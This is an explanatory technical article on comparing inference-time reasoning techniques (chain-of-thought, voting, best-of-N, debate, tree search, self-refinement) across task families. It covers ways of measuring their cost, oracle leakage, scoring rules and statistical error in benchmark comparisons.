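# Comparing inference-time reasoning techniques across kinds of task

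## The techniques, the task families and the question

An inference-time technique is a procedure that uses extra computation while a language model answers, without changing the weights it learned in training. One such technique is to prompt the model to write out its working. Another is to sample forty answers and return the most common one. Researchers proposed most of the basic techniques between 2021 and 2023, usually reporting results on a handful of tasks. Comparing them is hard because a technique's rank can change with the kind of problem, the model and the amount of computation available.

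### Tokens, temperature and computation

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model takes in everything so far, the prompt as well as its own output, and computes a score s for every token in its vocabulary. The sampling program converts the scores into probabilities,

p(i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T),

draws one token at random according to them, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end.

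The temperature, T, sets how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens. Suppose there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. The first is drawn 73% of the time at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. When T is close to zero, the top-scoring token is drawn almost every time, so repeated runs give nearly the same text. That suits a single attempt but is useless for a technique that needs different attempts at the same problem. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) accordingly used a temperature of zero for one attempt and 0.7 for a hundred.

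Producing a token takes one pass through the network, and each pass takes about the same amount of computation however hard the question is. A model that must answer at once can therefore do very little calculation. If it writes a hundred tokens of working first, it gets a hundred more passes, and each can use the intermediate results already in the text. Cobbe and colleagues saw this effect when they trained a model with 6 billion parameters to give only the final answer to word problems. It solved 5.2% of them, while the version that wrote out its solutions solved 20.6%.

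The extra forward passes alone do not explain the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) prompted models to print a row of dots before answering, with one dot for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. Accuracy was about the same as when the models answered without any working. At least in those models, the extra tokens had to carry some content to improve accuracy.

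### Three ways to spend it

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes all the texts a model could produce from a prompt as a tree. The prompt is the root, each possible next token starts a branch, and each finished answer is a leaf. An unfinished text, called a prefix, is a point between the root and a leaf. A technique can extend one path through the tree, sample many complete paths and reduce them to one output, or compare prefixes to choose which ones get more computation.

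Chain-of-thought is the simplest way to extend one reasoning path. Wei and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, with the steps written out, and the model then wrote its own steps before answering. Reasoning models do the same at greater length, because they are trained, usually with reinforcement learning, to write a long chain unprompted.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) also keeps to one path, with only one current answer at a time. The model writes a draft, writes feedback on it, and revises the draft using that feedback, for up to four rounds. If the model misreads the question in its first line, it can recover only by detecting the mistake itself.

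The sampling techniques start again from the prompt for each sample. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, in which the model writes several independent chains of reasoning and a program compares only their final answers, returning the most frequent one. The method assumes that correct chains are more likely than mistaken ones to reach the same answer.

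In best-of-N, the model writes N complete answers and the system returns the one with the highest score from a judge, instead of choosing by count. Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model to estimate the probability that a solution was correct, sampled 100 solutions per problem and returned the highest-scoring one. Both techniques keep every answer until the final selection, which can go wrong even when a correct answer is among the samples. Coverage, also called pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. No rule for picking one of those samples can solve a larger share of the problems.

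Multiagent debate doesn't fit neatly into either of these groups. In the version in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), several copies of a model first answer independently. Each copy then receives the others' answers and writes a new one, usually for two rounds. Every round produces complete answers, as sampling does, but after the first round the answers are no longer independent.

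The remaining techniques, known as tree search, work on prefixes. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) divides a solution into steps. The model proposes several candidates for the next step and rates the partial solution that each would lead to, and the search continues only from the best-rated ones. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) presents RAP, a method in which the model both proposes actions and predicts the situation that each would produce. Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm familiar from game-playing programs, then chooses which branch to explore next, balancing branches that have scored well against those it has hardly visited.

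An evaluator is anything that scores partial or complete solutions during inference. In Tree of Thoughts and for much of RAP, the evaluator is the answering model. A verifier is an evaluator separate from that model, such as the trained judge of Cobbe and colleagues or a program that checks plans. The difference matters a good deal for tree search, which reduces computation by dropping weak prefixes. If the search drops every prefix that leads to a correct answer, it can't reach one, however much longer it runs. Hariri and colleagues point out that pruning is safe only if the check is sound, meaning that any prefix it rejects has no correct continuation, and learned scores generally don't guarantee this.

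Practical systems often mix these approaches. For instance, one variant of RAP runs a tree search on word problems and then pools the final answers from its search paths.

### Five families of task

*Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (Parashar, Olson and colleagues, 2025) sorts reasoning tasks into five families: arithmetic, logical, commonsense, algorithmic and planning. The families overlap, since the standard algorithmic task consists of sums and could also count as arithmetic. Three properties of a task probably matter more than its family for predicting which technique will help.

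Tasks differ in three ways. The first is the form of the answer. Voting needs separate attempts to produce matching answers, which can happen with numbers and yes/no verdicts but rarely does with long plans. The second is whether a program can check an answer without already knowing the solution. Every benchmark has some way of marking answers afterwards, often a key, but a system working on a new problem has no key and can use only checks that don't need one. The third is the number of dependent steps, where each relies on the one before. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, and never repairs an error, it completes three steps correctly 86% of the time and ten steps only 60%.

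The usual test for arithmetic is GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues commissioned. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. There are 96 cookies, so each person gets 6. A program can do these calculations, but it cannot check whether they are the right ones for the problem.

ProntoQA, from *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022), tests logical deduction. A typical problem gives a set of rules in jumbled order, including "butterflies are lepidopterans", "lepidopterans are insects" and "insects are six-legged". It then states that Stella is a butterfly and asks whether Stella is six-legged. Other rules, such as "insects are arthropods", lead away from the goal. Saparov and He generated the problems from formal logic, so a program can parse the model's written chain and check it as a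 proof. They found that the models of the time mostly got single deductions right but did not systematically explore the alternatives when several valid deductions were possible.

The commonsense example is StrategyQA, which Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) built from yes/no questions like the title of their paper, *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* The question doesn't state the steps needed to answer it, so the model has to work out that it should ask when Aristotle lived and when the laptop appeared, then compare the dates. *Rethinking with Retrieval* (2023) reports an average of 2.93 steps per question. Much of the difficulty is in knowing the facts, and no program can confirm an answer that consists only of "no".

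Game of 24, the algorithmic task, gives four numbers and asks for an expression that uses each of them once and equals 24. A program can instantly check any proposed expression. It can also solve the puzzle by trying every sequence of operations. There are at most 36 ways to combine two of the four numbers, then 18 ways to combine two of the remaining three, then 6 ways to combine the last two, for a total of 3,888 sequences. The task is therefore of interest only as a test of how well a language model searches.

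In Blocksworld, one of the planning tests for language models in *PlanBench* (2022), the task is to find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. In one instance from Hao and colleagues, the red block is on the blue one, the yellow block is on the orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. The four-action plan is to unstack yellow from orange, put yellow down, pick up orange, and stack it on red. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) explains that VAL, an established program for checking such plans, tests whether each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes, and then whether the final arrangement matches the goal. The instances Hao and colleagues used need 2 to 12 actions, while those in *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) need up to 42.

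| Task | Form of the answer | Can a program check it without a key? | Dependent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | A number | No | 2 to 8 |
| ProntoQA (logical) | True or false, with a proof | Yes, if the model writes out the proof | 3 to 5 in the tests of Hao and colleagues |
| StrategyQA (commonsense) | Yes or no | No | About 3 |
| Game of 24 (algorithmic) | An arithmetic expression | Yes | 3 |
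| Blocksworld (planning) | A list of actions | Yes | 2 to 42 |

### One puzzle, three ways

The numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13 can be combined to make 24, as (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Yao and colleagues used this puzzle as an example and tested GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in May 2023, on a hundred fairly hard puzzles of the same kind.

One chain that works is 13 − 9 = 4 (leaving 4, 4 and 10), 10 − 4 = 6 (leaving 4 and 6), and 4 × 6 = 24. But the model has to write its first equation before it has tried anything. If it starts with 4 + 9 = 13, it is left with 10, 13 and 13, which can't make 24, so the chain can no longer succeed. About 60% of GPT-4's chains had already failed by the end of the first step. Overall, 4% of the chains succeeded, compared with 7.3% when GPT-4 wrote an expression straight away.

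Self-consistency samples a hundred such chains and takes the most common answer, and it solved 9% of the puzzles. Voting is a large part of the problem, because when only a few chains in a hundred succeed, the correct expression seldom gets the most votes. Successful chains can also split their votes between equivalent expressions, such as (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) and (13 − 9) × (10 − 4), unless these are counted as one answer. Yet at least one of the hundred chains was right in 49% of the puzzles, which Yao and colleagues report as an oracle result, the score a perfect judge would achieve. In this game a few lines of code can check an answer perfectly, so best-of-N with a program as verifier could have reached the full 49%.

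Tree of Thoughts treats each equation as a step. From the four starting numbers, the model proposes a list of openings, which might include 13 − 9 = 4, leaving 4, 4 and 10, and 4 + 9 = 13, leaving 10, 13 and 13. The same model then rates each set of remaining numbers three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" to bring to 24, and the program keeps the five best. If the ratings are accurate, they should eliminate 10, 13 and 13 here, before the model generates more tokens from it. The model extends the survivors by another equation, rates the results, and extends them once more. This solved 74% of the puzzles. Keeping only the best candidate at each step still solved 45%, so much of the gain came from rating each step before continuing.

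### Does one technique win everywhere?

Tree search did best on these puzzles, where success depends heavily on the first step, but it wrote about eighty times as many tokens per puzzle as a single chain. When Yao and colleagues tried a simplified tree search on other tasks, it scored 90% on 100 GSM8K problems, against 86% for a single chain, and 83% on 100 StrategyQA questions, against 82%. With so few questions, differences this small could easily be due to luck.

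Parashar and colleagues go further and conclude that no single technique consistently does best across tasks. Testing that claim requires a definition of winning. Technique A dominates technique B if A is at least as accurate on every task at every budget compared, and more accurate on at least one. The question is whether any technique dominates the rest, and how one would know. Published results alone do not settle it. Li (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search*, found that even among search methods, task definitions and procedures differ so much that direct comparison is hard. The cost of an answer, in tokens, model calls or money, differs at least as much between techniques.

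## Matching the cost of different techniques

Most inference-time techniques make a model write far more than a single chain of thought does. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) gives illustrative figures of 300 tokens for one chain, 1,600 for three rounds of self-criticism and 2,500 for a debate among three copies of a model. If the debate scores higher than the chain, the reason may be that the copies read one another's answers, or just that they wrote about eight times as much.

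Generating more text can raise accuracy on its own. Mirzaei tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, on 150 competition problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. One sampled chain solved 55.7% of them, and a vote over sixteen chains solved 69.3%. A technique that uses as many tokens as sixteen chains and scores 65% would therefore beat one chain by about nine points but do worse than voting with the same number of tokens.

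A fairer test gives voting the same budget. Self-Refine with three rounds of criticism makes seven calls to the model (a draft, three critiques and three revisions), so it should be compared with a vote over as many independent chains as the budget for those seven calls allows. Matching budgets requires a unit to measure them in, and every unit in use favours some techniques over others.

### Six measures of cost

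Suppose a question is 100 tokens long. A model could generate 2,700 tokens to answer it as one long chain, as nine chains of 300 tokens followed by a vote, or as a debate in which three copies of the model each write three answers of 300 tokens. Before writing its second and third answers, each copy rereads the question along with the latest answers from the other two.

| Measure | One long chain | Nine chains and a vote | Debate |
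|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Generated tokens | 2,700 | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Input plus output tokens | 2,800 | 3,600 | 7,200 |
| Price (US cents) | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Estimated machine time (seconds) | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Sequential tokens | 2,700 | 300 | 900 |

The number of queries is the number of texts requested from the model. It is easy to work out before running anything, but it ignores length, so it favours techniques that request a few long texts. For example, a reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens in one response has made one query.

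Generated tokens are everything the model writes, including critiques and debate messages that the user never sees. This measure omits the tokens the model reads, so it favours debate, Self-Refine and any other technique that feeds earlier text back into the model.

Adding input tokens to the count has the opposite bias, because it gives a token read the same weight as a token written. Reading a token takes less time, because a model can process all the tokens of a prompt together. Voting looks good on this measure, since each chain needs only the question as input.

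Providers charge different rates for input and output tokens. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gives the total price as c = α₁·n_I + α₂·n_O, where n_I and n_O are the numbers of input and output tokens and α₁ and α₂ are the provider's prices per token. The table uses the prices listed for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in *When Do Tools and Planning Help Large Language Models Think?* (Ghoshal and Al-Bustami, 2026), which are $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If a customer requests several samples from one prompt, the provider may charge for the prompt only once, which makes voting slightly cheaper still. Customers care about price, but it reflects the provider's commercial decisions as well as the work done.

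A measure based on arithmetic operations and memory transfer is closer to what the hardware does. A model with P parameters performs about 2P operations per token, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. The processor also has to fetch the parameters from memory, and it must do so again for every token the model writes. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) estimate how long the arithmetic and the fetching take and use the larger figure, doing this separately for reading the prompt and writing the answer. They assume eight A100 graphics processors running Llama 3.1 70B on sixteen requests at a time. With those values, their formulas give about 0.014 milliseconds per token read and 0.18 per token written. Because reading a token takes only about a twelfth as long as writing one, the rereading in the example debate adds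 only a tenth to its estimated processing time relative to voting.

These formulas leave out the work of reading the key-value cache, which matters for long texts. The cache stores intermediate results for every token so far, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. The model reads the whole cache each time it writes another token, so the total work of reading it grows with the square of the text's length. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) count this work in *Kinetics*, and estimate that beyond about 4,096 tokens it outweighs the arithmetic on the parameters by a factor of 10 to 1,000. For the same number of generated tokens, the single 2,700-token chain in the example needs nine times as much of this work as the nine 300-token chains combined, because 2,700² is nine times 9 × 300².

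Counting memory transfer as well as operations can also change which model looks efficient. When Sadhukhan and colleagues counted only operations, every Qwen3 model they tested, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, was the best choice over some meaningful range of budgets. Once they added memory transfer, the 14-billion-parameter model beat the 4- and 8-billion ones even at accuracies below 40%. The smallest model takes up 1.2 gigabytes, but its cache for a 32,000-token text takes up 3.5 gigabytes, so a small model loses much of its efficiency advantage when it has to write at length.

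Sequential tokens are a proxy for waiting time. Several copies of a model can write at once, so only the longest text in each round delays the answer. *Message Passing Enables Efficient Reasoning* (2026) defines the measure as

S = Σₜ maxᵢ G(i,t),

where G(i,t) is the number of tokens that copy i writes in round t. This favours voting strongly. With enough hardware, a hundred chains of equal length take no longer than one, while Self-Refine has to finish each round before it can start the next.

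Techniques can rank differently depending on whether you count total tokens or only sequential tokens, meaning those that must be generated one after another. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of improving a draft. One revises a single draft repeatedly. The other, Parallel-Distill-Refine (PDR), writes several drafts at once, condenses them into a short text and starts the next round from that. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and about 442,000 total tokens for each technique, repeated revision scored 90.4% and PDR 90.6%. All of the revision tokens were sequential, but only 172,000 of PDR's were. Across all the settings tested, PDR was the most accurate for a given number of sequential tokens, and repeated revision was the most accurate for a given total, because it discards no drafts.

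The sequential count somewhat favors PDR. It includes only the tokens on the path to the final answer, but a round that condenses several drafts can't begin until the slowest draft is finished, even if that draft contributes nothing to the answer.

### Shared caps

In June 2024, Wang and colleagues (not the group that introduced self-consistency) compared seven techniques at similar budgets: self-consistency, multi-agent debate, Tree of Thoughts and four others. In Reflexion, the model judges its own answer and, if it finds the answer wrong, notes what failed and tries again. Plan-and-Solve asks for a plan before the solution. Least-to-most prompting splits the problem into easier ones, and progressive hints feed earlier answers back to the model as clues.

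The main comparison allowed each technique at most 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. Self-consistency used its 20 queries to generate 20 reasoning chains. Debate used 18 queries, with six copies of the model answering in each of three rounds. Reflexion made up to ten attempts, with nine reflections between them. The test questions came from five datasets, with 100 from each: three mathematical datasets, one commonsense dataset, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

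Self-consistency performed best in nearly every comparison, except on HotpotQA and Game of 24. On HotpotQA, it only matched debate and Reflexion, and Plan-and-Solve did better when it also sampled several solutions and voted. On Game of 24, Tree of Thoughts beat self-consistency by a wide margin with GPT-4 but lost to it with the weaker GPT-3.5.

Debate and voting have the same accuracy up to six queries, because the first round of debate amounts to sampling six independent chains. From the seventh query, the copies of the model read one another's answers, and accuracy rises noticeably more slowly than it does when voting over more independent chains. The gap is wider when measured in tokens, because each later query also contains the earlier answers.

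These results gave good reason to question the original claims for several techniques, but the comparison was fairly coarse. Wang and colleagues gave no error estimates, and with 100 questions a difference of a few points could be due to chance. A shared cap also limits how much compute each technique can use but doesn't ensure that any two use the same amount.

*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion using token caps to match costs. It compared voting over separate chains with a sequential procedure in which the model keeps extending and checking its previous work. Each chain or step could use up to 4,096 tokens, so six of either had the same nominal budget of 24,576. The sequential procedure won in 43 of 45 configurations. Its largest lead was on AIME 2025, where it scored 76.7% and voting scored 30.0%.

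That doesn't make the amount of computation equal, because every step after the first has to read the earlier ones, and the budget doesn't count that reading. On hard problems, the cap may also have hurt voting more than the sequential procedure, since a chain that reaches 4,096 tokens without an answer contributes no vote, while a sequential step can continue from where the last one stopped. But unused tokens probably don't fully explain the sequential procedure's lead. In a separate test on graduate-level science questions, Sharma and Chopra forced both procedures to use their full budgets, from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, and the sequential one still led by 6.6 to 8.9 points. They acknowledge that it takes substantially longer to run.

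A cap can be much stricter than this. In *BOSS* (2026), every prompt and every generated token counts towards the limit, including text from parallel chains that the system later discards. The program makes a call only if the prompt and the longest answer it would allow fit within the remaining tokens. For example, if the limit is 10,000 tokens and a technique has used 7,500, the program won't make a call with a 600-token prompt and an answer of up to 2,000 tokens, because the total could reach 10,100. This prevents any technique from exceeding its limit, though some may leave much of it unused.

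### Comparing at measured cost

Mirzaei instead runs each technique in its normal form, then compares it with voting that uses the same number of tokens. Because voting can use any number of chains, its accuracy can be plotted as a curve against tokens used, which Mirzaei calls the sampling baseline. A technique is worth the tokens it uses only if its accuracy lies above this curve.

The procedure has five steps:

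1. For each question, the model writes a pool of 16 independent chains at a temperature of 0.7. The program records the final answer and the length of each.
2. To simulate voting with N chains, the program draws N of the 16 at random, without repeats. It takes the most common answer, checks whether it is right and adds up the lengths of those N chains. It does this 200 times and averages the results.
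3. Repeating this for N = 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16, and averaging over all the questions, gives eight points on the curve.
4. The technique under test answers the same questions. Its cost, c, is the average number of tokens it generates per question, counting every critique, reflection and message.
5. The program finds the two neighbouring points on the curve whose costs, c₁ and c₂, lie on either side of c. If their accuracies are A₁ and A₂, voting at cost c has an accuracy of

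A(c) = A₁ + (A₂ − A₁)(c − c₁)/(c₂ − c₁).

Reusing the chains means generating 16 per question instead of the 52 that eight separate experiments would need. This is valid because N chains drawn from a pool of independent chains have the same distribution as N new ones. The straight lines between points introduce a small error. Voting accuracy usually rises quickly and then levels off, so a line between two points on the curve runs slightly below it. This makes the baseline slightly too weak, which favors the technique under test.

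On MATH-500, a debate between three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, each answering three times, scored 64.0%, while a single chain of thought scored 61.3%. But the debate generated 4,814 tokens per question and the chain only 550. Almost nine chains could be generated with as many tokens as the debate used. Interpolating between the results for eight and twelve chains gives a score of 66.4% for voting at that token count. Debate therefore scores 2.7 points higher than a single chain, but 2.4 points lower than voting with the same number of tokens.

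The 95% interval for that deficit, −7.7 to +2.7 points, includes zero. This result therefore doesn't show that debate is worse than voting, but it does remove the evidence that debate helped.

Even the single-chain score depends on temperature, a setting that has little to do with debate. The chain that scored 61.3% ran at a temperature of zero, whereas the copies in the debate ran at 0.7. A single chain at 0.7 scored 55.7%, so the debate would seem to gain 8.3 points over it. Depending on the baseline, the debate's 64.0% could thus be reported as a large gain, a modest gain or a small loss.

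Mirzaei made 36 such comparisons across seven techniques and three model sizes, and no technique was reliably better than voting. Wunderlich and colleagues, however, found debate 1.3 points ahead of voting at a comparable estimated machine time, on a broad set of multiple-choice questions. The different measures of compute can't explain this disagreement, because Mirzaei didn't count reading, which favors debate more than using estimated machine time does. More likely explanations are that Wunderlich and colleagues used a much larger model, with 70 billion parameters, and different questions, and that they tried many numbers of copies and rounds and reported the best result.

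### What input tokens do to best-of-N

Mirzaei also checked the effect of the unit directly for one technique, a version of best-of-N in which the model writes eight solutions, then reads them all and picks the one it rates most likely to be correct. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B, it scored 71.3%, 7.7 points below voting at the same number of generated tokens.

This figure omits the many tokens that best-of-N uses to read eight full solutions. Mirzaei had stored the solutions, so the prompts could be rebuilt and their tokens counted. Across the settings, best-of-N read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for every token it wrote, while voting read only 0.22 to 0.37. Counting both kinds of token more than doubles the total for best-of-N but raises the total for voting by no more than about a third. With the totals matched, voting can use 13 to 16 chains instead of eight, and the deficit grows from 7.7 points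 to 9.1.

Results shifted in the same direction in the other settings with models below 7 billion parameters. With Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500, for example, the deficit grew from 14.1 points to 16.8. Charging four times as much for output as for input should give a result between the two. With the 7-billion-parameter model, best-of-N and voting were statistically indistinguishable on either count.

Mirzaei hadn't stored enough data to calculate the input tokens for debate, Self-Refine and Reflexion. These techniques also have the model reread material that voting never sends, so counting input could only make them look worse. In the main comparison, Mirzaei therefore counts generated tokens, the measure most favourable to the techniques that lost.

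### Whether one number can be fair

Hariri and colleagues object to treating a budget as a single quantity. Whatever unit the budget is measured in, they split the total into the amount used to generate candidates and the amount used to evaluate them, which includes scoring the candidates, deciding when to stop and choosing the final answer. Two systems that each draw sixteen samples can therefore have very different totals if one also runs a judge on every sample. Waiting time and peak memory don't belong in this total, and Hariri and colleagues recommend reporting them separately.

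Even with a carefully chosen unit, the comparison depends on how the computer is being used. One reason is batching, which means processing several requests together. The processor fetches the parameters once per step for the whole batch, and each fetch takes about 2.8 milliseconds by the formulas of Wunderlich and colleagues. On an otherwise idle machine, the long chain from the table occupies the processors for 2,700 steps, or 7.6 seconds. The nine short chains in the vote run side by side and finish in 300 steps, or 0.84 seconds, so the long chain uses nine times as much machine time. On a busy machine, other people's requests fill the rest of the batch, and the long chain and the vote use almost the same share of machine time.

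Caching makes a similar difference. Chains that start from the same prompt can share its part of the key-value cache, and the branches of a tree search can share everything up to the point where they diverge. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes ETS, a tree-search method that favours branches with more text in common. Compared with an earlier method, it reduced the cache by a factor of up to 1.8 and ran 1.4 times faster, with no loss of accuracy. The same tree search can therefore take much more memory and time on a server that keeps a separate cache for every branch than on one that shares it. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) argues that the cache becomes the largest cost of running a model as chains get longer, so cache sharing is likely to matter more for reasoning models than it did for the short chains of 2022.

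The number of sequential tokens doesn't fully determine the delay. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) points out that the same token budget can produce different delays depending on batching, cache reuse and whether the models are already loaded. Average delay can also be misleading. If a system makes a second call only for doubtful answers, the average wait may be short while the slowest few per cent of responses take longer than one long chain would have. Some delays involve no tokens. When Ghoshal and Al-Bustami let GPT-4o plan its work and query a database about historical events, accuracy on a small test rose from 47.5% to 67.5%, but the time per question rose from about 8 seconds to about 317, including time spent waiting for the tools.

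The same difficulty arises in theory. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) models a problem as a series of steps, each with a fixed chance of success per attempt. Working through the steps in one sequence is better than using parallel branches when the total number of tokens is fixed. If the amount of computation is fixed instead, parallel branches can often generate more tokens because no single text becomes very long, and this offsets some or all of the single sequence's advantage.

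In some cases, the unit used to measure the budget doesn't change which technique is better. Voting on the eight solutions that best-of-N has already produced takes fewer tokens, less money and less time than asking the model to choose among them, and it was also more accurate in Mirzaei's tests of models with fewer than 7 billion parameters. But for PDR and repeated revision, the better technique depends on whether tokens or seconds are scarcer. Any claim that one technique dominates another therefore has to include that unit.

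## Equal information, comparable scoring and statistical error

Two techniques can use the same number of tokens and still not be comparable. One may have had access to the correct answers, been better suited to the scoring rule, or scored higher by chance.

### Techniques that see the answer

When a model reviews and revises its own answers, its accuracy can depend heavily on what decides when to stop. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 up to two rounds of self-correction on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions. Accuracy was 75.8% before self-correction. It rose to 89.7% when the program checked each answer against the key and stopped once it was right, and fell to 41.8% when the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

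A procedure that consults the answer key, often called an oracle, can't lower accuracy, because it keeps every right answer and lets the model retry only the wrong ones. Random guessing on those retries would have done almost as well here. Each question has five options, so two different guesses among the remaining four would, on average, fix half of the 24.2% that the model got wrong, for a total accuracy of 87.9%. The 89.7% is therefore very weak evidence that the model can correct itself.

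Such a procedure measures coverage, since it succeeds if any of its attempts is right. To be fair, it should be compared with the coverage of the same number of independent samples, not with a vote over them. Wang and colleagues likewise advise comparing oracle-based techniques only with one another. In their tests with GPT-4, Reflexion beat self-consistency by a large margin when an oracle identified the correct answers. When GPT-4 judged its own answers instead, Reflexion did only slightly better than with random judgements. On GSM8K, GPT-4 accepted 99.2% of correct answers but rejected only 15.6% of wrong ones, so the oracle supplied information that the model mostly lacked.

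Verifiers can leak answers in the same way. Hariri and colleagues sampled 80 responses to each of 120 competition problems and used several rules to choose among them. Choosing with CompassVerifier, a model that reads the reference answer alongside each response, gave 89.17% accuracy, while voting gave 78.33%. They present the first figure only as a diagnostic, because new problems come without reference answers.

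A system can legitimately use a program that checks plans or arithmetic expressions, because the program needs no answer key, but every technique in the comparison should have the same program. On Game of 24, for example, a tree search that uses a checker should be compared with the 49% that a hundred sampled chains could have reached with the same checker, not the 9% they reached by voting.

Prompts also carry information. Worked examples show a model the expected format and a way to divide up the problem, so a technique that includes them has an advantage over one that gives only an instruction. Huang and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the Self-Refine experiments on CommonGen-Hard, where the model must write a text using every word on a long list. Only the later feedback prompt made that requirement clear, and self-correction raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues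 stated the requirement in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of this literature, found that many studies had used either oracle information or weak first prompts.

The last source of unequal information is tuning. Suppose ten configurations of a technique have the same true accuracy and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 4.6 points above that accuracy on average. Errors on a shared set of questions are correlated, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it can easily exceed the 1.3-point lead that Wunderlich and colleagues reported for the best of many debate configurations. Mirzaei avoided this by fixing one configuration per technique in advance, but may not have shown each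 technique at its best.

Using the same settings for every technique isn't always fair either. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measured how often four models solved each question at 16 to 38 temperatures. The temperature that gave the highest coverage depended on the number of samples. Any fixed temperature fell about 10% short of the best mixture of temperatures for at least some numbers of samples, while adjusting the temperature to the number of samples recovered much of the loss. These figures are for coverage and may not carry over to voting. Still, a comparison that uses a temperature of 0.7 for both four samples and a hundred may put one of them at a disadvantage. The best remedy is to tune every technique with similar effort on questions that are not in the test.

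### What counts as correct

Accuracy means different things in different task families: a correct final number on GSM8K, any valid plan on Blocksworld, and either a correct verdict or a valid proof on ProntoQA.

The choice of scoring rule can change how voting ranks against other techniques. Suppose a model writes a valid proof for half of a set of true-or-false questions, and otherwise makes a mistake and ends with a random verdict. Its verdict is then right 75% of the time. Voting takes nine such chains and returns one that reached the winning verdict. A tree search finds a valid proof 80% of the time and otherwise guesses.

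| Invented example | Right verdict | Valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| One chain | 75% | 50% |
| Vote over nine chains | 95% | 63% |
| Tree search | 90% | 80% |

Voting wins if only the verdict counts, but loses by 17 points if the proof has to be valid. A third of the chains that reach the right verdict do so by luck, and voting doesn't remove them because it counts only verdicts. The result also depends on which chain the system returns with the winning answer, and Hariri and colleagues recommend that researchers specify how that chain is chosen.

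Plans cause a different problem, because several valid plans can split the vote. Suppose 60% of a model's attempts at a Blocksworld problem produce valid plans, divided evenly among three different plans, and 25% produce the same invalid plan. A single attempt succeeds 60% of the time, but a vote over many attempts almost always returns the invalid plan, because it gets 25% of the votes and each valid plan gets only 20%. If the task had a single numerical answer and 60% of attempts reached it, voting would almost always return the correct answer.

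Chance levels also differ. If a model knows the answers to a share s of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance g of guessing right, its accuracy is

a = s + (1 − s)g, so s = (a − g)/(1 − g).

An accuracy of 60% therefore corresponds to answering 20% of yes/no questions without guessing, 50% of questions with five options and practically 60% of Game of 24 puzzles. The formula is a rough correction, since models rarely guess evenly, but it turns a ten-point gain on StrategyQA's yes/no questions into a gain of about twenty points.

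A technique has little room to improve a score that is already high. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 scored 95.5% on GSM8K with one ordinary chain, so no technique could have gained more than 4.5 points. Mirzaei's 7-billion-parameter model gained 3.3 points on GSM8K from voting over sixteen chains, and 6.5 on the harder MATH-500. A very hard test can also hide differences between techniques if none of them ever reaches a right answer.

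Some errors come from the grader, the program that reads the answers. Mirzaei tested it on 1,819 correct answers, each written in six ways, and it accepted them all. But a limit of 1,024 tokens per response cut off some solutions to MATH-500 problems before they reached an answer. In the worst case, Reflexion with the smallest model, the grader found no answer in 16% of the responses. Techniques that sample several solutions lost less than 1%, because they need only some of the samples to finish.

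The choice of which questions to score can change the conclusion. With the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, best-of-N scored 2.4 points below voting with equal compute. On the 109 of 150 questions for which every technique and every sample gave a readable answer, it scored 2.7 points above voting. Neither figure is clearly the right one, because the first partly measures the effect of the token limit and the second leaves out the longest and hardest problems.

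Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, can hide differences between techniques, because a model that has memorized an answer doesn't need search or voting to find it. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did much worse on the 2025 AIME than on older tests. This suggests that researchers had overfitted to the older tests, though the newer exam may also just have been harder. Contamination is easier to avoid with ProntoQA and Blocksworld, because a program can generate new problems at any time.

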